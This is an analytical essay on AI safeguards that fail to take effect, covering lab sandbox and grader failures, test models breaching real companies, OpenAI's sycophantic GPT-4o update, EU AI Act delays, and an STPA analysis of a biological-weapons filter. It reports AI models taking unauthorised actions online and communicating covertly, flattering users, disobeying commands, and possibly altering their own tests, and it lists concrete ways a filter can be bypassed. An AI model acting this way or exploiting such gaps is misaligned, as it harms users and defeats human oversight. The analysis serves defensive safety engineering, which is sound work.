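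The captain of the Herald of Free Enterprise likewise took the lack of a report to mean that the bow doors were shut. Laboratory staff can easily check that a rule is in effect, because software can repeat a test before every run. The software can test the sandbox by trying to reach the internet from inside it. To check what the graders see, an engineer could put a random word in the model's reasoning and search for it in the text that the grader receives. A harmless request that should be blocked could test the filter on conversations with contractors. These tests check the rule's effect, whereas a settings file that lists the internet as "off" shows only the intended setting. The panel light at Three Mile Island similarly showed only the command to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

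Counting blocked conversations can also reveal a missing filter. A filter that wrongly blocks only one harmless conversation in a million should block about 133 in 133 million, and the chance of it blocking none would be e^(−133), which is practically zero. False alarms are therefore evidence that the filter is running, provided that somebody counts blocks separately for each group of users. An overall total could hide the lack of blocks among contractors because it would still include everyone else's.

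The interval between checks limits how long a gap can last. If a fault arises at a random moment and staff check every *T* days, it stays hidden for *T*/2 days on average, or about 15 days with a monthly check. A check that must pass before each run can start is more effective, because it prevents tests from running with an existing fault. Anthropic now asks for verification before every evaluation. Each run still needs a monitor, since a connection can open halfway through.

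A warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. According to Casar's letter, a team at OpenAI saw unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody escalated it before the attack in July. Better tests would not have helped in these cases, which resemble Knight Capital's unread e-mails more than the open sandbox, where there was no warning to ignore.

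### Does disclosure show that the system works?

Anthropic presented its July findings partly as a success. It had reviewed its own records and informed the organisations concerned, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, and said they gave it "cautious optimism" that tighter controls could overcome this type of risk. It also suspected that its heavy investment in checking training environments had prevented worse. Google went further, saying it had not needed to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped in each case, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

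Casar answered that the earliest of the first three incidents had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response to Congress suggested its own systems would have caught any of them. He also asked whether the company could confirm there were only three. The fourth, which Anthropic disclosed after his letter, roughly doubled the undetected period. Redwood drew a wider conclusion from the leaked reasoning, arguing that more powerful systems will require developers to carry out their plans exactly, at a time when people may be supervising large amounts of careless or untrustworthy AI work.

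The evidence favours the critics on the sandbox and is more mixed on the graders. Anthropic found its sandbox failures by luck, when OpenAI's disclosure of a different failure prompted it to search its test records two days later. The other developers learned of theirs from Irregular. The developers found the graders' access to reasoning themselves, and Anthropic froze its training environments months before the summer's scandals. But if Redwood is right that this leak was a repeat, the earlier repair did not prevent it.

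A particular weakness of Google's argument is that the rule keeping the test offline failed, and the model stopped only after it had entered real systems. Three stops in three cases are also thin evidence. If the cases were independent, a model that stopped only 37 per cent of the time would still stop in all three about one time in twenty. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Google's Heather Adkins on the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly. Such training is reasonable as an extra safeguard, but it is a poor substitute for keeping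 the test offline.

A disclosure is useful to outsiders when it contains enough detail to check. Woodward complained that outside readers could not falsify anything in Irregular's account, because it gave no dates, no total number of incidents and no criteria for judging the repairs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had its own incident when Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, took unauthorised actions online. The institute's report named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times when staff detected them. Casar wanted the same from Anthropic, including its logs. Anthropic has since published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, and has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate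 and covers how the company uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

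## Slow execution in AI: withdrawing a model update and applying the EU AI Act

The sandbox and grading rules at the AI laboratories did not apply at all, and nobody noticed for months. Other safeguards do take effect, but only after harm has had time to build up. In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to the model behind ChatGPT and finished withdrawing it about five days later. Most of that delay came before anyone gave the order to withdraw it. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the organisations that had to make it work were not ready, and its main duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

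### An update that flattered its users

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. After the update it became *sycophantic*, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that many users complained, and that some said the model had supported delusions.

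OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out late on 29 April. It blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and gave no timings, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". Most of the dates below come from the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Some expert testers find that the model feels slightly off, and OpenAI decides to launch |
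| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| The next two days | OpenAI monitors early use and user feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as expected, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version |
| About Tuesday 29 April | The rollback ends, roughly 24 hours after it began |

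About three and a half days passed between the start of the release and the first countermeasure, and the rollback took another day. OpenAI did not say when the first complaints arrived, so its accounts do not show how much of that time went to noticing the problem and how much to deciding what to do. The decision was slow if users were already complaining on Friday, whereas detection was slow if the complaints only became clear on Sunday.

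If users moved to the new version evenly over one day, kept it for three days and moved back evenly over another, the total exposure was roughly 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 4 full days. An instant rollback on Monday would have cut this by half a day, or an eighth. Starting the same slow rollback on Saturday would have cut it by two days, or half. The change to the system prompt reduced the harm by an unknown amount, but it does not alter the comparison much.

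The *system prompt* is text that OpenAI places in front of every conversation. OpenAI could change it within hours because this did not require changing the model, and it reported that the change reduced much of the negative impact. Like Jason Lemkin's code freeze, the new prompt was only an instruction to a model whose training favored the opposite behavior, so OpenAI still had to replace the model. Using both was sensible because the prompt change quickly fixed part of the problem while OpenAI carried out the slower rollback, which fixed all of it.

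OpenAI took a day over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. A faster withdrawal carries its own risk. At Knight Capital, technicians spread a fault to seven servers by hurriedly removing new code from them.

### The earlier decision to launch

OpenAI could have stopped the update before release. Its *offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did its *A/B tests*, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers were uneasy, but OpenAI relied on the good test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In STAMP's terms, the launch was an unsafe control action, and the withdrawal was a correct command that came late because OpenAI decided late.

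OpenAI's measure of success made the fault hard to see. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests also rely partly on those ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in them even if it was more flattering rather than better. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed something odd had less reason to suspect a new version and report it.

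The company promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy before release, and in some cases to let volunteers try a version first. These measures all act before release and would not speed up a rollback. That is the right priority, because an instant rollback would have saved little. Testers' unease will sometimes be misplaced and hold back good updates, but delaying an improvement by a few days does little harm compared with giving bad advice to a very large number of people for a few days.

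### What the AI Act's duties depended on

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and places the heaviest duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, who must manage risks, use training data of adequate quality, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. Some must also have an outside body assess their product before they sell it.

High-risk systems are either AI for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, or AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU moved the dates for both groups in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

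| Provision | Start date before the Omnibus | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

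Applying the high-risk duties required several things that companies could not supply themselves. One was a set of *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Companies also needed guidance from the Commission. Each member state had to appoint authorities to supervise the rules, and those authorities had to designate the bodies that assess products.

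EU legislators wrote in the Omnibus that the standards, the guidance, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products had all come late, but they did not explain why. Part of the explanation is that one delay caused another, since an authority must exist before it can designate an assessment body.

The plan also relied on 27 governments appointing their authorities on time. If each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all 27 would was 0.9^27, or about 6 per cent, so the EU should have expected gaps. By December 2026, more than a year after the August 2025 deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority and eleven other countries had only temporary ones, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a report by Politico. That leaves thirteen countries with permanent ones.

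The EU has few ways to speed up a government. The Commission had sent "high-level political letters", and it could eventually start infringement proceedings, which are also slow. In STAMP, the member states are actuators, but they are also controllers with their own priorities, and in this case neither the Commission nor Parliament could act in their place.

### Six days to spare

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in late 2025. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council, which represents national governments, approved the text on 29 June (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026). The EU published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Without it, the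 first high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August.

The postponement was also decided late. The missing authorities were on record by August 2025, but companies had no settled date until six days before the original August 2026 deadline. Until then, they could not be sure whether to prepare for it or wait. Companies that prepared paid for compliance work, done without standards, that those that waited were able to put off. Some companies may now expect the next deadline to move as well.

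### Postponing the duties or enforcing them without standards

The legislators justified the postponement by arguing that starting on time would have raised costs sharply and could have made the duties less effective. Without common standards and guidance, authorities in different countries could have interpreted the same duty differently. A small company would have struggled more than a large one to work out what counted as adequate risk management, and a mistake could have led to a fine.

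The objection to enforcing on time is stronger for products that need an outside assessment. If no body is authorised to assess a medical device under the new rules, its manufacturer cannot comply and may have to keep a useful device off the market. Enforcing the rules anyway would have repeated the mistake on the Herald of Free Enterprise, whose officers received an order they could not carry out as written. The Omnibus eases the shortage of assessment bodies by letting those that already assess such products check their AI too, under certain conditions, and gives them until January 2028 to apply for a separate designation.

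The same objection is much weaker for the listed uses. Among these, the scheme for designating assessment bodies currently covers only biometric systems, so most providers did not have to wait for an assessor. Harmonised standards are also legally optional, since a company may show compliance another way. Yet the listed uses received the longer extension, 16 months against 12 for products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU could have started with the duties that depend least on standards, such as keeping technical documentation, and postponed the rest. Instead, it postponed the three sections of the Act that contain the high-risk duties almost as a block.

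The argument against postponing the duties is that companies will sell and change many systems in the meantime. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a developer would make six or seven during a 16-month postponement. These updates were to one chatbot, which is not in itself a high-risk system, and their number does not measure how much more capable each version was. But a hospital or employer that buys a tool built on such a model may be using something quite different by the time the duties start.

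Leveson wrote in 2004 that a basic discovery now took two to three years to become a commercial product, which might be obsolete in five. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to the listed uses 40 months after the Act entered into force, and to products after 48 months. A company could thus develop a product, sell it and begin to replace it before the rules for it apply.

The regulated systems can also change in ways that make the rules fit less well. Leveson borrows the term *asynchronous evolution* from Jacques Leplat for cases in which one part of a system changes and the others do not follow. The engineers who designed safeguards for early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor adjusted the device, but doctors later implanted pacemakers in children. The longer the gap between writing a rule and applying it, the more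 of its assumptions are likely to stop holding. However, standards written in 2027 can take account of newer systems, which favours waiting, provided that the standards are published.

### Systems that the duties will never reach

Postponement also has a permanent effect, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties. The postponement therefore exempts every new model that reaches the market between August 2026 and December 2027. Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

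The duties will therefore take hold gradually. If companies replace or substantially redesign their systems at random times, every five years on average, the time constant is five years, and about two-thirds of the systems on sale in December 2027 would still be exempt at the end of 2029. A chatbot with frequent updates may lose its exemption sooner, depending on which changes count as significant, while a stable product could keep it for a decade.

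The legislators could have limited this effect by delaying the start date but keeping the old cut-off for exemptions. Systems sold after August 2026 would then have had to comply from December 2027. Companies would have objected that they could not design for standards that did not yet exist, but they would have had 16 months to adjust.

The new date may not work either. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start, and guidance for regulated products by 1 August 2027. For the standards, the legislators wrote only that support should be in place "in due time". They could instead have tied the duties to the publication of the standards. Companies would then never have faced duties without standards, but slow standardisation could have delayed the duties indefinitely.

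### A ban that started before everyone was ready

The EU did apply one new rule without waiting for all the supporting institutions. Since 2 December 2026 nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The second category is the most relevant to a chatbot like Grok. Unlike the high-risk duties, the ban has no exemption for systems already on the market.

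On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU that digitally undress people were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest sites could be reached from at least two EU countries. Agora had tested the ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that none rejected it, eight began the process without payment and five delivered a nude image free of charge. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick.

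The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026. At that rate, they would have had about 26 million between 27 July, when the ban became law, and 2 December, when it applied. This indicates only the scale of continued use, since traffic may have varied and many visits produce no image. The delay gave legitimate companies time to add filters, but sites built for undressing people could comply only by closing.

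The first-day count shows that nobody had blocked the sites in advance, but not that the ban has failed, since authorities need time to open cases. The division of responsibility suggests that enforcement will be slowest where it falls to national authorities. The Commission's AI Office has sole charge of systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and the Omnibus also gave the Commission powers over AI built into the largest platforms. Grok on X would probably come under one or both. Small undressing sites, if they use other companies' models, would mostly fall to national authorities. In Austria, the Green MEP Lena Schilling complained that there was nobody to monitor the ban.

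In the meantime, victims and organisations can go directly to court, and breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission also sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they limit the spread of such apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Pressure on intermediaries could work faster than a case against each site. Agora found that all ten sites used the network company Cloudflare, eight accepted a Google login and at least five took payments through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal.

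Guidance is late here too, because the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The ban therefore offers some evidence of how the high-risk duties might have worked if they had started without support. Applying the ban on time did not by itself remove the sites, but it created a legal basis for complaints, court cases and questions to large companies, which the postponed duties do not provide. The comparison is imperfect, because a ban on a recognisable abuse needs much less interpretation than a duty to manage risk adequately.

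However, the ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexual activity but not realistic pictures of partial nudity. One of the images that caused the outrage over Grok showed the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban would generally not cover such a picture, although X's own announced rule for Grok did cover bikinis. If such pictures continue to appear, the reason will be the legislators' decision, not poor enforcement.

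### Late decision or late effect?

With the GPT-4o update, the delay was mainly in deciding to act, and the remedy arrived within about a day of OpenAI's decision. The EU's 2024 decision on high-risk duties was timely, but it took effect late because the institutions that had to support the duties were not ready. The ban on undressing tools was delayed in both ways, since EU legislators acted only after the tools were in widespread use, and the authorities that would enforce the ban were then incomplete.

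The Omnibus is harder to classify because it contains both delays and new choices. One way to separate them is to ask whether each change would have been needed if the standards and authorities had been ready on time.

| Change in the Omnibus | How to read it |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties start 12 or 16 months later | Delay, which the legislators justify with missing standards, guidance and authorities |
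| Existing product assessors may check AI as well | Delay, since they stand in for assessors not yet designated |
| Older systems get four more months to mark AI-made content | Delay, to give companies time to adapt |
| Systems used only for convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger people | New decision, which takes some systems out of the high-risk group |
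| Machinery moves to its own safety law, with equivalent AI rules due by August 2028 | New decision about which law applies |
| Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, where they previously had to ensure it | New decision, which weakens a duty |
| AI-made intimate images without consent become illegal | New decision, which adds a prohibition |

The duty to ensure that staff understand AI had applied since February 2025 and is now weaker. This contradicts the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which states that nothing already in force was rolled back.

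The distinction affects who has to act. More staff for the standardisation organisations or pressure on Vienna and Brussels could shorten a delay, but neither would bring back a duty that the legislators removed. The Omnibus also adds a ban and narrows the definition of a safety component, so neither critics who call all of it deregulation nor supporters who call it a mere change of dates describe it fully.

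The new date also changes what counts as late. Before 27 July 2026, an investigator could have described the high-risk duties as a correct command that was about to miss its deadline. Since then the command has had a later deadline, and a company without a risk management system in 2027 is not breaking it. If the duties start in December 2027, they will be on time under the amended law but 16 months late under the 2024 law. An investigator needs the second figure to know how long people went without the protection.

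## A worked analysis: finding where an AI safeguard could fail to take effect

Most of the flaws described so far were found only after something had gone wrong. STPA looks for such flaws while engineers can still change the design. This section applies it to an invented safeguard. The developer of a large language model decides that the model must not help anyone make biological weapons. People use the model through the developer's app, through a programming interface that other companies build products on, and through a cloud company that resells it. The developer orders that a filter must block requests for such help on all three routes.

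### Who commands what

The order comes from the developer's safety team. The filter is a small separate model that scores how likely each request is to seek help with biological weapons. It returns the verdict "block" when the score reaches a threshold the team chose. A program called a gateway collects the verdict and signals to the *model service*, the software that runs the main model and delivers its answers, whether to answer. Engineers install and configure these components. The cloud partner runs its own copies, which its own engineers update.

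In STAMP's terms, the safety team is the controller and the order to block is its command. The control path consists of the filter, the gateways and engineers at two companies, and the controlled process is the model service. The team gets feedback from test results, counts of blocked requests and a monthly report from the partner. The loss to prevent is deaths in an attack that the model made easier, and the hazardous state is a user receiving help with such an attack.

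The analysis assumes that the order, including its threshold, is right, and classifies every failure from the safety team's level. If a filter scores a harmful request too low, that therefore counts as a failure to carry out the order.

### Ten scenarios

Leveson and Thomas's list has seven lines for the control path and three for the process. Thomas turns such lines into sentences with blanks. For the first line, the completed sentence would be "The safety team orders the block, and the partner's service does not receive the order." The analyst then asks what could cause this if something has failed, and what could cause it if everything works as its designers specified. For a software safeguard, the second question usually has more answers.

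The partner may never receive the order. The safety team announces the rule on an internal channel that the partner's engineers cannot read, and the employee who used to forward such notices has changed jobs. The partner's monthly report does not mention the rule because its engineers do not know about it.

The filter may receive a request and not respond in time. To keep the service fast, an engineer has set the gateway to let a request through if the filter doesn't respond within half a second. On a busy afternoon, the filter takes longer than that. The team's tests don't reveal the problem because they run on quiet days, when the filter always responds in time.

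The filter may give a correct verdict that has no effect on the service. Engineers often run a new filter in a trial mode to count the harmless requests it would have blocked. In this mode, the gateway records each verdict but delivers the answer anyway. If nobody ends the trial on the programming interface, the gateway keeps recording correct verdicts while users receive the answers the filter flagged.

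The order may arrive in the wrong form. The safety team writes that the filter must block any request that scores 80 or more out of 100. The partner's copy gives scores from 0 to 1, so no request can reach 80.

The filter may receive the order correctly but carry it out badly. In one of the partner's regions, the servers still run last year's version of the filter, which misses many requests that the current version would catch. Similarly, Knight Capital's eighth server was the only one with the wrong code.

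The gateway's instruction may reach only part of the service. The service removes a blocked answer from the screen, but it has already saved the text in the conversation history, which the user can download.

The filter may block something the team never ordered it to block, such as a nurse's question about storing vaccines. The direct harm is small, but hospitals complain, and a sales manager adds them to a list of customers whose requests skip the filter. Harmful requests from those hospitals' accounts then go unblocked.

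The service may receive the instruction to withhold an answer but not act on it. API customers can queue thousands of requests to run overnight. The service reads the rules only when it accepts a job, so any job accepted before the instruction arrives will run to completion under the old rules.

The service may also respond to a block in a harmful way. Its software treats the block as a technical error, so it sends the request to a backup model, as it does after any error, and the filter is not connected to that model.

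Finally, the service may behave as if it had received an instruction when it has not. The main model is trained to refuse many harmful requests, so on a route without a filter it refuses the team's test requests by itself, and the team concludes that the filter works. The missing filter starts to matter when the developer installs a new model that refuses less often.

STPA scenarios are a useful source of test cases, so the table gives a test and a design remedy for each. Most of the tests need the filter to always block an agreed harmless phrase, so that nobody has to send a dangerous request.

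| Scenario | Design remedy | Test that would show the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The partner never receives the order | The partner's servers fetch the current rules from the developer, and stop serving the model if they cannot | Add a harmless test rule and see which routes apply it by the deadline |
| The filter is too slow | The gateway withholds the answer until it has a verdict | Slow the filter down on purpose in a test copy of each route |
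| Trial mode never ends | Trial mode expires on a fixed date, and blocking starts | Send the phrase from a user's account and see whether an answer arrives |
| The threshold is on the wrong scale | The rule states its scale, and the software rejects impossible values | Send harmless requests with known scores just above and below a test threshold |
| One region has an old version | A server gets no requests until it reports the current version | Send a phrase that only the current version blocks |
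| The history keeps the blocked answer | The check comes before the service shows or saves anything | Search the test account's history and downloads for the blocked text |
| The filter blocks harmless requests | Exemptions need the safety team's approval and expire | Send ordinary biology questions on every route, and list all exempt accounts |
| Queued jobs follow old rules | The service checks the rules again before it delivers an answer | Queue a job, add a test rule, then let the job run |
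| A block triggers the backup model | Blocks have their own code, and the backup has the same filter | Trace a blocked request and list every model that received it |
| The model's refusals hide a missing filter | The log names the component that stopped each request | In a test copy, replace the model with a program that answers everything |

Some remedies have drawbacks. If the gateway withholds every answer that has no verdict, a filter that is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time would stop the service for almost nine hours a year, and the engineers responsible for keeping it running will object. A simpler backup filter is a reasonable compromise, although it will block more harmless requests.

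Several of these weaknesses can combine. Suppose the partner's smallest region still has the old filter, the safety team runs all its tests through the app, and the monthly report gives only the total number of blocks across all regions. The team records the order as carried out and, on that basis, approves a more capable model for all three routes. No single row of the table covers this scenario. The easiest way to prevent it would be to report blocks separately for each region.

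### What a test score leaves out

Developers usually measure a filter by giving it a set of harmful requests and counting how many it stops. The result describes only the requests that reach the filter. If *c* is the share of harmful requests that reach it and *d* is the share of those that it stops, the share that gets through is

1 − *c* × *d*

Suppose that the filter stops 99 per cent of harmful requests in tests, but that the partner's service, which receives 4 per cent of all harmful requests, has no working filter. The filter then stops 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95 per cent, of all harmful requests, and about 5 per cent get through, five times the rate in tests.

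| Out of 10,000 harmful requests | Never reach the filter | Reach it and get through | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops 99%, full coverage | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Filter stops 99%, covers 96% | 400 | 96 | 496 |
| Filter stops 99.9%, covers 96% | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Filter stops 99%, covers 99.9% | 10 | 100 | 110 |

Making the filter ten times better at recognising harmful requests would prevent 86 of the 496 failures, while connecting it to nearly all the traffic would prevent 386. The better filter would also make the test score more misleading, because 41 times as many harmful requests would get through as the score implies.

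The calculation is optimistic in assuming that harmful requests are spread across the routes in the same proportions as ordinary ones. An adversary could try every route. If half of the harmful requests went to the partner's unfiltered service, the filter would stop just under half of them, even though 96 per cent of ordinary traffic passed through it.

### Why every route needs its own sample

The safety team could measure coverage by sending the agreed phrase 300 times, spread across the routes in the same proportions as real traffic. If 1 per cent of traffic had no filter, the chance of all 300 being blocked would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So if the filter blocks all 300, the uncovered share is probably below 1 per cent.

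This is good evidence about large gaps. If the partner's whole service had no filter, 300 requests would be almost certain to reveal it. Now suppose that only the partner's smallest region has no filter, and that it carries 0.1 per cent of all traffic. The chance that at least one of the 300 requests goes there is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26 per cent

The team would therefore miss the gap about three times out of four. It would need about 3,000 requests distributed like real traffic for a 95 per cent chance of reaching the region at least once, but a single request sent there deliberately would reach it. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would receive 100,000 in that region.

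Every route therefore needs its own sample. If a flaw affects every request on a route, one test will reveal it. For an occasional flaw, such as a slow filter that lets 1 per cent of requests through, about 300 tests on that route give a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The tests also have to cover the busiest hours, because the filter may be idle throughout 300 tests run at night.

An order that lists three routes may cover many more in the software. The app may have web, phone and desktop versions. The programming interface may have a current and an older version, each of which accepts both immediate and queued requests, and the partner may have five regions. That makes 12 routes and, at 300 tests each, 3,600 tests, which a program can run automatically. If the team instead distributed its tests in proportion to ordinary traffic, it would have to send about 300,000 to get 300 from the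 smallest region.

The list of routes should not come only from the safety team, because a route the team left out of its order may be missing from its list too. Billing records are a useful second source, since a route that serves paying customers usually generates charges. The test phrase can show that the filter ran but not that it recognises real requests, because a special rule for the phrase could keep working after the rest of the filter had broken. The team still needs a separate test of the filter's accuracy.

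### What published analyses of AI systems found

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their nine control diagrams cover the development of the systems as well as their use. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company.

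In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts that help analysts work out how people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They tried the prompts on an imaginary agent that searches chats for bomb threats on behalf of an intelligence agency.

| Study | What it analysed | Scenarios | Commands that were not carried out | How the researchers checked the results |
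|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Three systems | Grouped by type, such as missing feedback between teams | An insulin pump that releases too little, described as an unsafe control action | Against the literature and with experts |
| Mylius | One published design | Four, all from one of 18 hazards | One of the four | No comparison with incidents |
| Barrett and colleagues | One general control loop | 16 in the main discussion | Five of the 16 | One hypothetical example |

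Execution gets the smaller share of attention in all three, partly because of how the researchers define a scenario. Rismani and colleagues describe loss scenarios as circumstances that could lead to an unsafe control action, which leaves out safe commands that have no effect. Mylius includes both kinds of scenario in his description of the method. His one case of failed execution is a command that the software sends but does not complete because of a bug, with no check to reveal the failure, and he also lists it as an unsafe control action. The label makes little difference to his analysis, but an analyst who looks only for unsafe commands may overlook safe ones that fail to take effect.

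The five execution scenarios from Barrett and colleagues mostly concern an AI system that does not comply. In one, the system ignores a command because obeying would create a hazard, and in another it avoids a command by claiming that its sender is an imposter. They also mention delays, transmission errors and the teams who install updates, but their main discussion builds no scenario around these. The faults in Copilot and in Irregular's sandbox were of this more ordinary kind, so analysts who use the prompts for a safeguard like the filter should add such causes themselves.

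Rismani and colleagues add a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which a system's abilities or uses grow faster than its safeguards. For example, a filter that reads only typed text would cover less of the traffic once the model also accepted spoken requests. Mylius found causes that the safety case had not made explicit, including pressure to finish work and staff without the authority to enforce a shutdown. He points out that the safety case was not meant to be exhaustive, and he does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

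None of the three studies reports comparing its scenarios with real incidents, so they show that people can apply the method to AI but not that it predicts failures. Leveson and Thomas mention a better kind of test. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. For AI, a researcher could give analysts the design of a safeguard that later failed, without telling them the outcome, and see whether they describe the flaw. The researcher would also have to count the other scenarios they list, because a list of 500 would probably include the flaw anyway.

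The resemblance between the filter scenarios and earlier accidents is not evidence of this kind, because anyone who knows what happened at Knight Capital will think of an old version running on one server.

### The objections

STPA takes a lot of time. Asking ten questions about each of 12 routes gives 120 combinations for a single order. Thomas reports that experts on one project needed less than 15 minutes to list causes for a scenario, and at that rate analyzing the filter would take up to 30 hours. A real product has many more orders. Rismani and colleagues held monthly meetings for eight months on the insulin system alone.

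Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google made this judgement itself, in hindsight, and about a service rather than an AI safeguard, but the pilot took modest effort. Mylius suggests starting with the most serious hazards, and 30 hours is little time to spend on a filter against biological weapons.

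The results also depend on the analyst. Someone who draws the partner's service as a single box will never ask about its smallest region. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can leave out parts of a system, and recommend that several people work separately and compare their lists. The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many flaws both analysts missed. If one analyst finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, of which they have found 23. The estimate is too low if both analysts tend to miss the same flaws, which is likely if they took the same course. Thomas says, based on trials of his own method, that his formal procedure makes the results depend less on the analyst, though it takes longer to teach.

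Managers may find it harder to accept that STPA gives no probabilities, because they have to decide which of the ten flaws to repair first. Leveson and Thomas answer that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before the detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. They have seen project teams dismiss hazards as "marginal" although each had a reasonable scenario in which it could occur.

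This is a good reason not to invent numbers at the design stage, but it does not rule out measurement later. Once the filter is running, the developer can use the scenarios to choose what to count, such as how often the filter responds too late and how much traffic each route carries. The developer still won't know how often somebody will try to misuse an uncovered route, and so has to set priorities by the severity of the possible harm.

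The last objection is that a language model is not a simple actuator like a valve, and nobody can list everything it might do. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach works for much more advanced AI, and note that no hazard analysis method can be guaranteed to find every hazard.

Research on systems that change their own behaviour while running helps to show how widely the objection applies. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) classifies such changes by what engineers can establish beforehand. Some changes do not affect safety. For others, the system chooses from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe, either always or under conditions that the system checks first. Nobody can assess the hardest changes until the system is about to make them.

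A model service that switches to a backup when busy chooses from a fixed set of backups, so engineers can confirm in advance that each one has the filter. The main model's answers are more like the hardest changes, so the filter has to judge each one as it comes. The objection is therefore serious for the model but much weaker for the software around it, and nine of the ten scenarios concern that software or the people who run it.

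This would change if the developer let an AI agent maintain the gateways. The control path would then contain a component whose actions nobody could list in advance, and the agent could also alter the tests meant to reveal a gap. The analyst could still ask the same ten questions, but the tests would have to run from accounts and machines the agent cannot reach.
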